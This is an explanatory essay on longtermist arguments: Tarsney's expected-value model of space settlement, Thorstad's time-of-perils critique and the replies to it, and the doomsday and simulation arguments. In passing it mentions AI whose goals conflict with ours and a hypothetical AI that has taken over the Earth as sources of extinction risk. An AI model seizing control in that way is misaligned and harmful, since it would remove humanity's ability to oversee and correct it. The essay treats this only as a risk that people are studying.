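|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 0.0000012 | 540 years | 0.0000012 | Certainty is not enough |
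| 10^-3 | 0.00034 | 10,000 years | 0.000012 | Certainty is not enough |
| 10^-4 | 3.32 | 100,000 years | 0.00012 | 30 per cent |
| 10^-5 | 33,200 | 1 million years | 0.0012 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 10^-6 | 4.74 × 10^7 | 5.6 million years | 0.012 | 1 in 48 million |
| 10^-8 | 4.49 × 10^11 | 1 billion years | 1.19 | None |
| 10^-9 | 4.37 × 10^15 | 10 billion years | 4.72 | None |
| 10^-10 | 4.37 × 10^19 | 100 billion years | 5.85 | None |

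(For a rate of 10^-8, Tarsney's text later gives 4.39 × 10^12 units. That appears to be a slip, since his equation gives the figure in the table.)

The required credence falls from an unattainable level in the second row to one almost anyone would accept in the fourth. If two people agree about *r*, they will usually agree about the grant, even if one thinks expansion very unlikely and the other thinks it nearly certain. They will disagree only when *r* is in a fairly narrow band around one event per 10,000 years.

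### How soon the universe would have to end

For every *r* in the table that is 10^-8 or higher, at least 99 per cent of the safety grant's value arrives within a billion years. When *r* is 10^-8, Tarsney calculates that less than one unit arrives after about four billion years. A collapse 20 billion years away would therefore reduce the total of 4.49 × 10^11 units by less than one.

When *r* is 10^-9, the collapse would destroy more than one unit of value, but only about three millionths of the total. The collapse destroys most of the value, roughly 86 per cent, only when *r* falls to around 10^-10. Even then, about 6 × 10^18 units remain, compared with 1 for the health grant.

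The collapse would have to come much earlier to reverse the choice. With no nullifying events, the safety grant passes 1 unit about 16,000 years after settlement begins, so a collapse 20 billion years away is more than a million times too late. The dispute about dark energy therefore hardly affects this choice, although it matters a great deal to how large the future could be.

The rows for the lowest rates are unreliable in any case. Tarsney ignores the expansion of the universe, which becomes significant over billions of years, and overestimates the number of stars outside the Virgo Supercluster. His settlers leave the supercluster after about 550 million years, and at an *r* of 10^-9 more than 99 per cent of the calculated value comes after that. He accepts these errors because the safety grant already has the higher value before the settlers leave. At an *r* of 10^-9, its value by then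 is about 10^13 units.

Based on the same column, Tarsney tentatively suggests that people who accept longtermism should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions. If *r* were 10^-5, nearly all of the value would fall in the first million years. He adds that anyone who gives substantial credence to rates below 10^-10 also has good reason to care about the much longer term.

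### Averaging over the rate

The organisation does not know *r* either. Tarsney is reasonably confident that it is below 1 in 100 a year, but he sees no clear reason to rule out 10^-20. Averaging the possible rates and looking up the safety grant's value at that average can badly underestimate its expected value. Suppose civilisation will certainly expand, and the organisation has a credence of 99.9 per cent that *r* is one in a thousand and 0.1 per cent that it is one in a million. At the average rate, which is just under one in a thousand, the grant is worth about 0.0003 units. But the average of its values at the two rates is about 47,400 units, because it is worth 47.4 million units at the lower rate, and a 0.1 per cent chance of that contributes 47,400. The first figure is too low by a factor of more than a hundred million.

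A long period without a nullifying event is also evidence for the low rate. If *r* is one in a thousand, civilisation has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going 10,000 years without one, whereas at one in a million it almost certainly will. After 10,000 years without such an event, someone who started with the credences above should have about 96 per cent credence in the low rate. As Tarsney notes, uncertainty about a constant rate therefore has the same effect on the calculation as a rate that falls over time.

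Ideally the organisation would assign a credence to every possible value of every term in the equation. Tarsney thinks this would be mostly guesswork, and the answer would depend on the parts of the distribution that are hardest to guess, the very small credences in very favourable values. He instead sets a minimum credence at one point for each important quantity, choosing a level below which he thinks a person would be overconfident:

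- at least 1 in 1,000 that civilisation expands to the stars;
- at least 1 in 1,000 that *r* is one in a million or lower;
- at least 1 in 100 that settlement spreads at 80 per cent of the speed of light or faster;
- at least 1 in a million that a star supports as many minds as in Bostrom's estimate, 10^25, which gives 10^20 units per star per year.

The last three are conditional on expansion. All the remaining credence goes to unfavourable assumptions, where *r* is one in a thousand and there is no expansion.

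The expansion minimum alone adds almost nothing to the safety grant's value, because at one event per thousand years the grant is nearly worthless with or without expansion. Adding the minimum for *r* gives one chance in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) that the grant is worth at least 4.74 × 10^7 units, so its expected value is at least 47.4. The safety grant then beats the health grant on two assumptions that many people would consider modest. With all four minimums, its expected value is at least 1.6 × 10^11. Almost all of the increase comes from the one-in-a-million credence in densely populated stars, and very little from the higher speed.

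The figure of 47.4 leaves some room for more sceptical credences. A person who accepts 1 in 1,000 for expansion could lower the credence in a rate of one in a million or less to about 1 in 47,000 before the health grant became the better choice. A rate of one in a million would give our civilisation roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, and it seems rash to be 99.99 per cent sure that we will not last that long. But other mammals cannot build bombs or engineer pathogens, and nobody has a sample of technological civilisations to compare with ours. Tarsney argues that people cannot be extremely confident that the future will be no safer than the present. That is persuasive against near-certainty, but it does not show that the right credence is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

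An anonymous reviewer of the paper was far more sceptical about two of the other minimums, and suggested that credences in the densely populated stars and the high speed might be as low as 10^-1000. No payoff in the model is large enough to offset a credence that low. Even with *r* at zero, the expected value of the grant is only about 10^57 units without the denser stars, which increase it by a factor of less than 10^16. Tarsney replies that such a credence is overconfident, because both scenarios need only technology that appears feasible and motives we can understand. He concedes that this is partly a matter of judgement and encourages readers to substitute their own minimums.

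His argument is the stronger one. Someone who starts with a credence of 10^-1000 would need about 167 independent pieces of evidence, each a million times more likely if the idea is true than if it is false, to consider it as likely as not. Even a working prototype would fall far short, which makes this an odd attitude to take towards an engineering problem. The disagreement doesn't affect the figure of 47.4, which depends on neither the denser stars nor the higher speed.

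### Stars that are worse than empty

Each minimum credence guarantees a minimum expected value from one kind of good outcome. This guarantees a minimum for the total only if the remaining outcomes do not reduce it. The speed of settlement and the rate of nullifying events cannot be negative, but the value of the life around a star can be. Tarsney states in a footnote that he assumes the expected value of everything short of the densely populated stars is at least zero.

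Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, who examined a draft of the paper in 2022, object that Tarsney needs to defend this assumption. They imagine stars surrounded by as many minds as in Bostrom's estimate, all of them suffering. In Tarsney's units, one such star cancels out about 3 × 10^15 ordinary settled stars with 300 million happy people each. If the suffering scenario has more than about 3 × 10^-16 of the credence given to ordinary settlement, the two together have negative expected value. Tarsney refuses to give the happy version a credence below one in a million, and anyone who agrees with him will find it hard to justify a credence low enough to avoid this result for the suffering version.

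Friedman and colleagues nevertheless think that the good possibilities probably outweigh the bad ones, so they do not claim to have overturned his result. Their objection weakens the method more than the conclusion. If the enormous outcomes can be bad as well as good, a minimum credence in the good ones is not enough, and the organisation has to estimate the difference between two very small, uncertain credences. This problem affects even the figure of 47.4 units, since that calculation simply assumes a positive value of 30,000 units per star.

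### The first thousand years

Friedman and colleagues also object that the model accounts for nullifying events only after the first thousand years. A sceptic who doubts that anyone can predict a grant's effects ten years ahead is unlikely to accept that they will last a thousand years before anything can cancel them. Formally, Tarsney can answer that *p* is the change in the probability that civilisation exists at the end of the thousand years, so it should already be lower if the grant's effect is likely to fade earlier. But the argument about humanity's total working hours includes no estimate of how likely that is. It also assumes that the money helps, though badly chosen research might make a catastrophe more likely, which would make *p* negative. Tarsney describes his argument for the value of *p* as minimal and allows that someone could defend a smaller one, for instance on the ground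 that the world is too chaotic for us to predict our effects even decades ahead.

The effect of a smaller *p* depends on which of Tarsney's results one uses. In the expansion model with a known *r*, a *p* ten thousand times smaller would lower the break-even rate only tenfold, to about one event every 74,000 years. Without expansion, the safety grant could not win at any rate once *p* fell below a sixth of his value. The 47.4 units fall in direct proportion to *p*, so a *p* only about 50 times smaller would be enough for the health grant to win on those two minimums.

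The result also depends on such long odds because *p* is small. The grant makes a difference to survival with probability 2 × 10^-14, and nearly all of the 47.4 units come from a scenario that the organisation gives a one-in-a-million chance. The organisation would therefore be giving up about 333 lives for a 2 in 10^20 chance of producing some 2.4 × 10^25 healthy years. Tarsney calls such choices Pascalian, after Pascal's argument for betting on the existence of God. He proposes measuring how Pascalian a choice is by deleting each option's best and worst outcomes, up to some small probability, and finding how large that probability must be before the preferred option changes. Here, it is enough to delete the safety grant's best outcomes, with a total probability of 2 × 10^-14. Tarsney worries about this himself, although he thinks people who are willing to maximise expected value whatever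 the odds can accept the result. A better model of space settlement would not show whether anyone should be willing to do that, because it is a question about decision rules.

A larger *p* would greatly strengthen the case for the safety grant. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, $1 million buys a reduction of 10^-7, five million times Tarsney's figure. (Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.) The safety grant then does more good than the health grant even without expansion, at any *r* below 0.06 a year. It may do more good even if we count only people alive today. Friedman and colleagues point out that extinction would kill them too, and assume seven billion people with about 40 years left each, which comes to 280 billion healthy years.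 (They give 28 billion, which appears to be a slip.) If the catastrophe would otherwise come soon, the safety grant saves about two days of healthy life at Tarsney's 2 × 10^-14, but 28,000 years at 10^-7, nearly three times what the health grant achieves.

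## Whether the risk of extinction will fall

Tarsney assumes that the danger to civilisation stays constant, and his results depend heavily on how high it is. Many people who think the danger is high today expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan, in *Pale Blue Dot*, imagined civilisations on many worlds gaining the power to destroy themselves before they learned to control it. Some perish, while others set limits and "safely pass through the time of perils". Parfit's related idea of the hinge of history is that we live at an unusually influential time. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and hopes that humanity will become safer as it matures.

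The hazard rate is the probability that a civilisation that exists at the start of a century will end during it. The time of perils hypothesis holds that this rate is high now but will become very low if we survive the next few centuries. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that anyone who thinks present risk is high needs this hypothesis to show that reducing that risk has enormous value.

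### If the risk never falls

Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which each century that humanity survives has the same value *v* and each century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. (This *r* is a probability per century, whereas Tarsney's is a rate per year that also covers other nullifying events.) A programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 – *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

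If humanity gets through this century, it can expect 1 + (1 – *r*) + (1 – *r*)² + … centuries, counting this one. The sum is 1/*r*, so survival is worth *v*/*r*. The programme raises the probability of survival by *fr*, and its value is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of the programme does not depend on the size of *r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, cutting it by 1 per cent raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. If *r* is 2 per cent, the same cut adds only 0.02 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries. In both cases the programme is worth 0.01*v*, or 1 per cent of the value of one century. Even a programme that removed this century's risk completely would be worth only one extra century.

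In this model, greater danger does not make prevention more valuable, although people usually assume it does. Cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is, and cutting it by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but 0.005*v* when it is 20 per cent, because when the risk is high, a civilisation saved from one disaster will probably meet another soon.

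Programmes that reduce risk for longer are worth more, though not much more when risk is high. Cutting the risk by 10 per cent in every future century is worth 0.56*v* if *r* is 20 per cent. Growth in the value of successive centuries makes a larger difference. In *High risk, low reward*, the later journal version of the paper, Thorstad lets the value of the *n*th century grow in proportion to *n*, *n*² or *n*³. The last is roughly what happens when settlers spread through space in all directions. A 1 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.05*v*, 0.45*v* or 6*v* at a constant risk of 20 per cent. At 0.02 per cent the figures are 50*v*, 500,000*v* and 7.5 billion *v*. Faster growth therefore makes the level of risk matter more, because it puts more of the value in later centuries, which we are unlikely to reach if risk is high.

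### If the danger passes

Suppose instead that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a lower level *q* for good. A civilisation that has just reached safety can expect (1 – *q*)/*q* more centuries, which is 9,999 if *q* is 0.01 per cent. To get there it must survive all *N* dangerous ones. A cut in this century's risk is worth

*fv*[1 – (1 – *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 – *r*)^(*N*–1) × *v*(1 – *q*)/*q*.

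The first term is the value of the extra centuries humanity might survive while still in danger, and it never exceeds *fv*. The second is the value of the extra chance of reaching safety. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent per century afterwards, a 1 per cent cut in the risk now raises the chance of reaching safety by 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 9,999 centuries expected at the lower risk gives about 16*v*, compared with 0.01*v* under constant risk.

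The value of a 1 per cent cut changes as follows with the length of the danger and the risk afterwards.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.1% | 1.6*v* | 0.28*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.01% | 16*v* | 2.7*v* | 0.30*v* | 0.01*v* |

(Thorstad tabulates a 10 per cent cut, which is worth ten times as much. His text attributes the top figure, 160*v*, to a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and table give it for 0.01 per cent.)

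Thorstad explains why the length matters by comparing a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of death each day for a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first has a 64 per cent chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on improving that chance. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

High present risk can also make prevention more valuable in this model, unlike in the simple one. The large term is proportional to *r*(1 – *r*)^(*N*–1), which is greatest when *r* equals 1/*N*. The value of a relative cut in risk therefore rises with the present risk up to 50 per cent if the danger lasts two centuries, but only up to 10 per cent if it lasts ten. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent can make a strong case for reducing it, but only if they expect the danger to pass soon.

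### Reasons to expect a fall

The 16*v* figure requires the risk to fall by a factor of 2,000, so an argument that humanity will become somewhat safer is far from enough. Thorstad also notes that people who think the risk is high usually blame new technology. Later technology will be even more powerful, which on its face suggests that the risk will rise. To expect it to fall, these people need a reason to think that control over technology will improve much faster than its destructive power.

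Settling space is one way the risk might fall, since a single disaster could no longer kill everyone. Thorstad accepts that this would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Most of Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from human activity, particularly engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) with goals that conflict with ours. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI that had taken over the Earth, or from people determined to carry a pathogen there. Distances of many light years would give better protection, but it would take millennia to spread people that far apart.

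In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader replied that colonies on Mars would have airlocks, close monitoring and early warning from the deaths on Earth, and thought the number of settlements could double every century. There would then be eight within three centuries, which would be plenty if they failed independently. Even six settlements, each with a 20 per cent chance of destruction per century, would all perish in the same century only about once in 16,000 centuries. But if even 1 per cent of today's danger came from causes that could reach every settlement, the total risk could not fall below 0.2 per cent, however many settlements there were, and the 16*v* would shrink to 0.8*v*. Thorstad's objection therefore holds even if settlements multiply much faster than he expects.

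Better defences might reduce the risks that settling space would not. A 2020 working paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Thorstad discusses, models an economy that divides its workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Risk is proportional to *C*^*ε*/*H*^*β*, where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety, and the exponents set how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying, so the best policy moves workers into safety. Under some values of the exponents, the risk first rises and later falls towards zero, fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

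Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he has three objections. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the feared risks come from technology, which the safety sector also needs. Second, safety research can itself create danger. A system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it, which is why Ord advises against developing such systems now. Third, the fall in risk depends on societies spending the best possible amount on safety, but a country that pays for global safety gets only part of the benefit, so each would rather leave the cost to others.

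A 2,000-fold reduction in the risk may still be possible. Another reader pointed out that engineers routinely reduce the failure rates of aircraft and computers by that much. But engineers do this partly by studying failures, and nobody would survive an extinction to study it, so people could learn only from near misses and smaller disasters.

Sagan himself hoped that humanity would become wiser. Ord develops this hope by treating humanity as a young agent that might acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad complains that neither explains why wisdom should grow so much or how it would reduce the risk. To test the effect of unity, he compares a world government with a country that has 5 per cent of the world's population, slightly more than the United States has. The world government would represent twenty times as many people, and so would have at most twenty times as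 much reason to prevent extinction. Even if the risk fell by the same factor, it would only drop from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, and the cut would be worth 0.16*v*.

That calculation leaves out the most obvious benefit of unity. Separate states build weapons because they fear one another, and a single government would have no rival to fear. Unity could therefore reduce the danger of war by much more than a factor of twenty. The objection about patience is harder to answer. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future people, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

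The last candidate is a stable order maintained by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Thorstad sets this aside in a footnote, saying that it raises questions too difficult to address in a paper. In the online version, he limits his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI. This is a large omission, because such an order is the mechanism that would most easily produce a steep and lasting fall in risk. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that AI systems could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He expects the world to move from one arrangement to another until it reaches one that lasts. He also expects cheap detection and sterilisation to defeat biological attacks, and puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50 per cent.

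Such a system would need to prevent its own corruption as well as attacks by others, and it might preserve a bad government as effectively as a good one. A permanent tyranny that destroyed most of humanity's potential would be an existential catastrophe. Shulman's mechanism therefore makes long-term stability easier to imagine, but does not show that it would be good.

### What survivors would learn

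Several readers objected that assuming a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction ignores the evidence of survival. As with Tarsney's rate, people living after 79 centuries of survival should conclude that the risk was probably low all along.

This is correct, but it does not restore the value of reducing risk today. Suppose someone assigns a credence of one half each to a world where the risk per century is always 40 per cent and a world where it is always 0.01 per cent. Their estimate of the risk is 20 per cent for this century and would fall to about 0.25 per cent after ten centuries of survival. The risk is constant in both worlds, even though the falling estimate looks just like a time of perils. A 1 per cent cut is therefore worth 0.01*v* in each world, and the same on average.

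It is easy to get a much larger answer by mistake. The cut removes 0.2 percentage points of risk on average, and survival is worth about 5,000*v* on average. Multiplying the two gives 10*v*, a thousand times too much. As one reader put it, the calculation borrows its risk reduction from worlds that will always be dangerous and its long future from worlds that never were. The time of perils hypothesis needs both in the same world. (Tarsney's averaging over his *r* gives a large result because he assumes that the grant adds the same *p* to the chance of survival however safe the later world is.)

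### How much credence is enough

Thorstad says in his abstract that the hypothesis is "probably false", and in his conclusion that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that neither claim is enough to show that the expected value is low. He argues that critics neglect model uncertainty when they calculate only within the model they find most plausible. A 1 per cent credence in a model with very high stakes can outweigh a 99 per cent credence in models with low stakes, unless an equally large bad possibility cancels it out.

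The calculation supports his claim. With 1 per cent credence in the two-century version and 99 per cent in constant risk, a 1 per cent cut in risk is worth 0.01 × 16*v* + 0.99 × 0.01*v*, or about 0.17*v*, which is seventeen times its value under constant risk alone.

But 0.17*v* may not be enough to favour reducing extinction risk in a particular choice. The fund described earlier could save 1,000 lives with vaccines, or lower the probability of extinction this century by one in a billion with a safety programme. With ten billion people in each century and a present risk of 20 per cent, the safety programme is worth 50 lives if the risk stays constant and about 80,000 if it falls after two centuries. At 1 per cent credence in the fall, the average is about 850 lives, slightly fewer than the vaccines would save. The programme matches the vaccines at a credence of about 1.2 per cent, or 7 per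 cent if the danger lasts ten centuries. A larger future population would lower both thresholds.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to the 1 per cent itself. The version of the hypothesis that produces enormous value combines several claims: the risk is now 10 to 20 per cent, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low without exception for a million years or more. The largest estimates also assume a growing population and little chance of a terrible future. Thorstad sees no reason to start at 1 per cent for all of these together, or even at one in 100,000. There are countless rival detailed stories about the future, and most must have tiny probabilities. For example, he would assign a probability of less than 10^-100 to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced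 to listen to Christmas carols for ever.

He also objects to repeated appeals to small credences. If longtermists answer doubts about falling risk, population growth and decision theory this way, they must multiply the credences together. Three credences of 1 per cent make one in a million, and enough such reductions would make the expected value of even a very large payoff small.

Chappell replies that he was explaining how expected value works, and that his 1 per cent was an illustration for people who find it reasonable. He also considers the carols far less credible than a fall in risk. He is right about the logic, because the conclusion of Thorstad's 2022 paper requires the hypothesis to have a negligible probability, and the paper did not argue that it does. Thorstad has since made that claim, though his list of conditions makes the hypothesis look more all-or-nothing than it is. A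 10 per cent credence that the risk falls to 0.1 per cent after two centuries adds as much value as a 1 per cent credence that it falls to 0.01 per cent. The total expected value therefore depends on how quickly credence declines as the imagined risk gets lower. If credence falls by less than a factor of ten for each tenfold reduction in risk, the safest futures contribute the most.

A comparison with the carols gives little guidance on whether extinction risk will fall. The risk was low for most of human history, since otherwise we would not be here, so a return to low risk has a precedent. One reader of Thorstad's paper argued from this that a fall is no more surprising than permanently high risk. Another answered that if large jumps in risk are rare, we should expect the present level to persist. The first then conceded that such considerations might support 90 to 99.9 per cent confidence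 that the hypothesis is false. That leaves a credence in the hypothesis of 0.1 to 10 per cent, which could be above or below the 1.2 per cent the fund needs.

### Other paths

A sudden drop is only one way for risk to fall. Rethink Priorities' report *How bad would human extinction be?* examines 20 combinations of a path for the risk and a path for the value of each century. The risk paths include exponential decline and a sequence of dangerous periods, which the report calls great filters. The time of perils is the case with a single filter. Each additional filter lasting two centuries, with a 20 per cent risk of extinction in each, would reduce the chance of survival to 64 per cent of what it would otherwise be. If nearly all the safe centuries came after the last filter, one additional filter would reduce the 16*v* to about 10*v*, and nine would reduce it to 0.3*v*.

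Rethink Priorities found that reducing risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each with many assumptions, and that the value also depends on persistence, meaning how long the reduction lasts. Extending a short-lived reduction helps most, with diminishing returns after that. In the two-century model, a 1 per cent cut is worth 16*v* if it lasts one century and 32*v* if it lasts for both dangerous centuries, but making it last longer adds almost nothing. If the danger continues for ten centuries, the cut is worth 2.7*v* when it lasts one century and 27*v* when it lasts all ten. To achieve that, institutions founded today would have to keep working for a thousand years.

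The value of reducing risk stays finite in all 20 scenarios, even over unlimited time. Rethink Priorities concludes from this that a minuscule credence in one scenario cannot overshadow the rest. No scenario can dominate by having infinite value, but a large enough finite value can still dominate an average, as the 16*v* did at a credence of 1 per cent.

Even gradual declines in risk that look alike at first can give very different results. A reader of Chappell's essay, tobycrisford, objected that a vast future requires implausibly tiny risks in later centuries. He withdrew the objection after working out that the expected length of the future is infinite even if risk falls only in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of centuries survived. But this expected length grows extremely slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risk runs 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on, and the Earth stays habitable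 for another billion years, humanity can expect only about 45 more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 1 per cent is then worth 0.15*v*.

If the risk instead falls from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of lasting the whole billion years, and the same cut is worth about 17,000*v*. Both paths start at 25 per cent, and in the next century the risk would be 11 per cent on this path and 20 per cent on the other. Existing estimates of this century's risk already differ by more than the gap between those two figures.

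## Inferring the future from our own position: the doomsday and simulation arguments

We cannot observe how the risk of extinction will change over time, but people have used two arguments to try to infer something about the future from the fact that we are alive now and not at some other point in history. According to the doomsday argument, a vast human future is much less probable than it otherwise seems. The simulation argument raises the possibility that a vast future exists, but that we are living in a computer simulation of its distant past and have little influence over that future.

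### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, according to *Forecast for the Next Eon*. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. In the argument, people are like balls in an urn. Suppose an urn holds either ten numbered balls or a million, and you draw number 7. You had a one in ten chance of drawing that ball if the urn holds ten and a one in a million chance if it holds a million, so the draw favours ten balls by 100,000 to 1.

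If all human beings are numbered in order of birth, someone alive today has a birth rank of about 10^11, because about that many people have been born so far. Suppose you think it equally likely that 2 × 10^11 or 2 × 10^14 people will ever live. If you could equally well have been any of them, your chance of having your rank is 1/(2 × 10^11) in the short history and 1/(2 × 10^14) in the long one. By Bayes' theorem, you multiply your original odds by the ratio of these chances, which is 1,000. Even odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the short history. Someone who began 99.9 per cent sure of the long history would end up thinking the two about equally likely.

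The exact rank hardly matters. It depends on which prehistoric creatures count as human, but any rank that occurs in both histories gives the same ratio. Gott's version doesn't need the two starting credences either. If you have a 95 per cent chance of being in the middle 95 per cent of all humans, then the number of people still to be born is between 1/39 of the number born so far and 39 times that number, or between about 2.6 billion and 3.9 trillion. (Gott himself mainly measured time instead of births.)

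This reasoning would reverse the decision of the fund that was choosing between vaccines and a safety programme. The fund had a credence of 1 per cent in a future of 10^15 lives and 99 per cent in one of 10^11. Counting the people already born, the long history has about 5,000 times as many people as the short one, so the fund's credence in the long history falls to about two in a million. The safety programme would then save about 102 lives in expectation instead of 10,100, while the vaccines would save 1,000. Assuming a larger future wouldn't raise the programme's expected benefit, because a future with ten times as many lives would end up with a tenth of the credence.

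A fund that started with different credences could still choose the safety programme. If it spread its credence evenly over every factor of ten between 10^11 people and 10^45, the largest total in Newberry's table, the expected number of people would be about 10^43 before the update and about 8 trillion afterwards. The safety programme would then be worth some 7,700 lives, which is still more than the vaccines, even though the doomsday argument had reduced the expected number of people by 30 orders of magnitude.

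### Self-sampling and self-indication

The doomsday argument depends on what Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, calls the self-sampling assumption, which says that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the set of observers you might have been, such as all humans who ever live. The argument uses this assumption to set your chance of having a particular rank at one divided by the total number of people.

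Bostrom's paper also gives an example in which Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow, and that otherwise they will be the only two people who ever live. If there would be 20 billion descendants, a random member of that larger population has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of being one of the first two. So even if the biological odds of conceiving are 50%, self-sampling implies that the couple's chance is about one in ten billion. Most people find it incredible that the couple could learn this about their own bodies merely from being early.

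The usual way to block the doomsday argument is to add the self-indication assumption, under which you should treat your existence as evidence that many observers exist, because a larger population gives you more chances to exist. In the example with the two histories, you first multiply the odds by 1,000 in favour of the long history, because it contains 1,000 times as many people. Taking account of your rank then multiplies them by 1,000 in favour of the short one, so the odds return to where they started. Olum (2000) argues in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that they should.

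The standard objection to self-indication is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence already favours the populous theory by a trillion to one. If they ran the experiment anyway and it favoured the other theory by a billion to one, the philosopher would still be 99.9 per cent sure of the populous one. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (Ćirković 2001) examines several arguments for self-indication and judges them flawed or inconclusive.

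But *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the doomsday argument is also presumptuous, in the opposite direction, because it produces extreme certainty about distant times that nobody has observed. Modesty is therefore not a reason to prefer either assumption.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, claims to have a doomsday argument that survives self-indication. He argues that civilisations elsewhere can satisfy the preference for more observers, so that preference is no evidence of how many people will live here. He estimates the risk of a global catastrophe in the coming century at about 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over the whole century, which is close to Ord's one in six. If the risk continued at that annual rate, Tarsney's safety grant would come out worse than the health grant even if people could settle other stars.

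Other civilisations probably do not rescue the doomsday argument so easily. If short-lived and long-lived civilisations are equally common, each kind contains the same number of people with a birth rank of 10^11, so knowing your rank gives you no reason to think yours is short-lived. If short-lived civilisations are 1,000 times as common, the odds that yours is short-lived are again 1,000 to 1, but they come entirely from that assumption, and your birth rank does not change them.

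### What statisticians still dispute

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend the doomsday shift by imagining a reasoner called Alice. They ask how probable it is both that someone with exactly Alice's memories exists and that she is the person selected from everyone who ever lives. Alice knows her birth rank, so she could occupy only one place in history. Her existence is therefore equally probable in a short history and a long one, provided both reach her rank. The probability that she is selected is 1/*N*, where *N* is the total number of people. Multiplying the two probabilities leaves the 1/*N* term, which keeps the factor of 1,000.

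On this account, self-indication does not help. A factor of *N* appears only if Alice leaves her rank out of her description of herself, since she could then be anywhere in the sequence. Including her rank introduces a second factor of 1/*N*, which cancels the *N* and leaves the first 1/*N* in place.

The statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006 that Alice should use only the first step. On his view, her evidence is that someone with her memories exists, which rules out histories too short to contain her but doesn't otherwise change the odds, so there is no doomsday shift. Brewer and colleagues reject this because using only the fact of her existence favours populous universes and would make Alice presumptuously confident that life is common. They and Neal disagree about whether "I am the one with these memories" adds anything to "someone has these memories", and no observation of humanity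 or the universe is evidence for either side.

One objection to the selection step is that it misleads people in unusual positions. If a calamity left Alice as the last human alive, she could count backwards from the end, find that her rank was 1, and infer that few people had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference but say that her plentiful other evidence about the past would outweigh it. They compare her to someone from Monaco who knows nothing about the populations of countries and concludes, with 75 per cent confidence, that Monaco has more people than the United States. Any statistical method will mislead someone who happens to get unrepresentative data, as the few people from Monaco do.

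On that defence, a method is good if it misleads few people within a single history. Self-sampling does well by that standard, since 99 per cent of all humans would be right to bet that they are not among the first 1 per cent. But we already know our rank. If history were run 1,000 times, with a fair coin deciding each time whether it was short or long, the person with rank 10^11 in each run could be asked to guess which. If they all reasoned as though theirs were the only run, each would be 99.9 per cent sure that history was short, and about half would be wrong. This seems the fairer test for someone who has to act on what they know, and it favours Neal. A defender can reply that there may be only one history, and that our credence about its length doesn't describe a series of coin tosses.

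Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference. Alice can apply the argument to *Homo sapiens* or to the whole genus *Homo*, and either way she gets a factor of 1/*N*, where *N* is the total for that class. The genus has a longer past, so her rank in it is higher and its future looks longer. They require only that the class be large enough for the question. But if Alice compares herself with nobody else, the factor disappears and she gets Neal's answer. Brewer and colleagues call such a small class a mistake. Neal would deny this, so the choice of class still decides whether there is a doomsday argument.

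### The simulation argument

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the enormous computing power that a technologically mature, or "posthuman", civilisation might have. Bostrom calls a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind an "ancestor-simulation", and estimates that running one would take at most about 10^36 operations for 100 billion people who live 50 years each. The planet-sized computer in his estimate of future population could finish it in a millionth of a second.

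The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

*f* = *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*n*/(*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*n* + 1),

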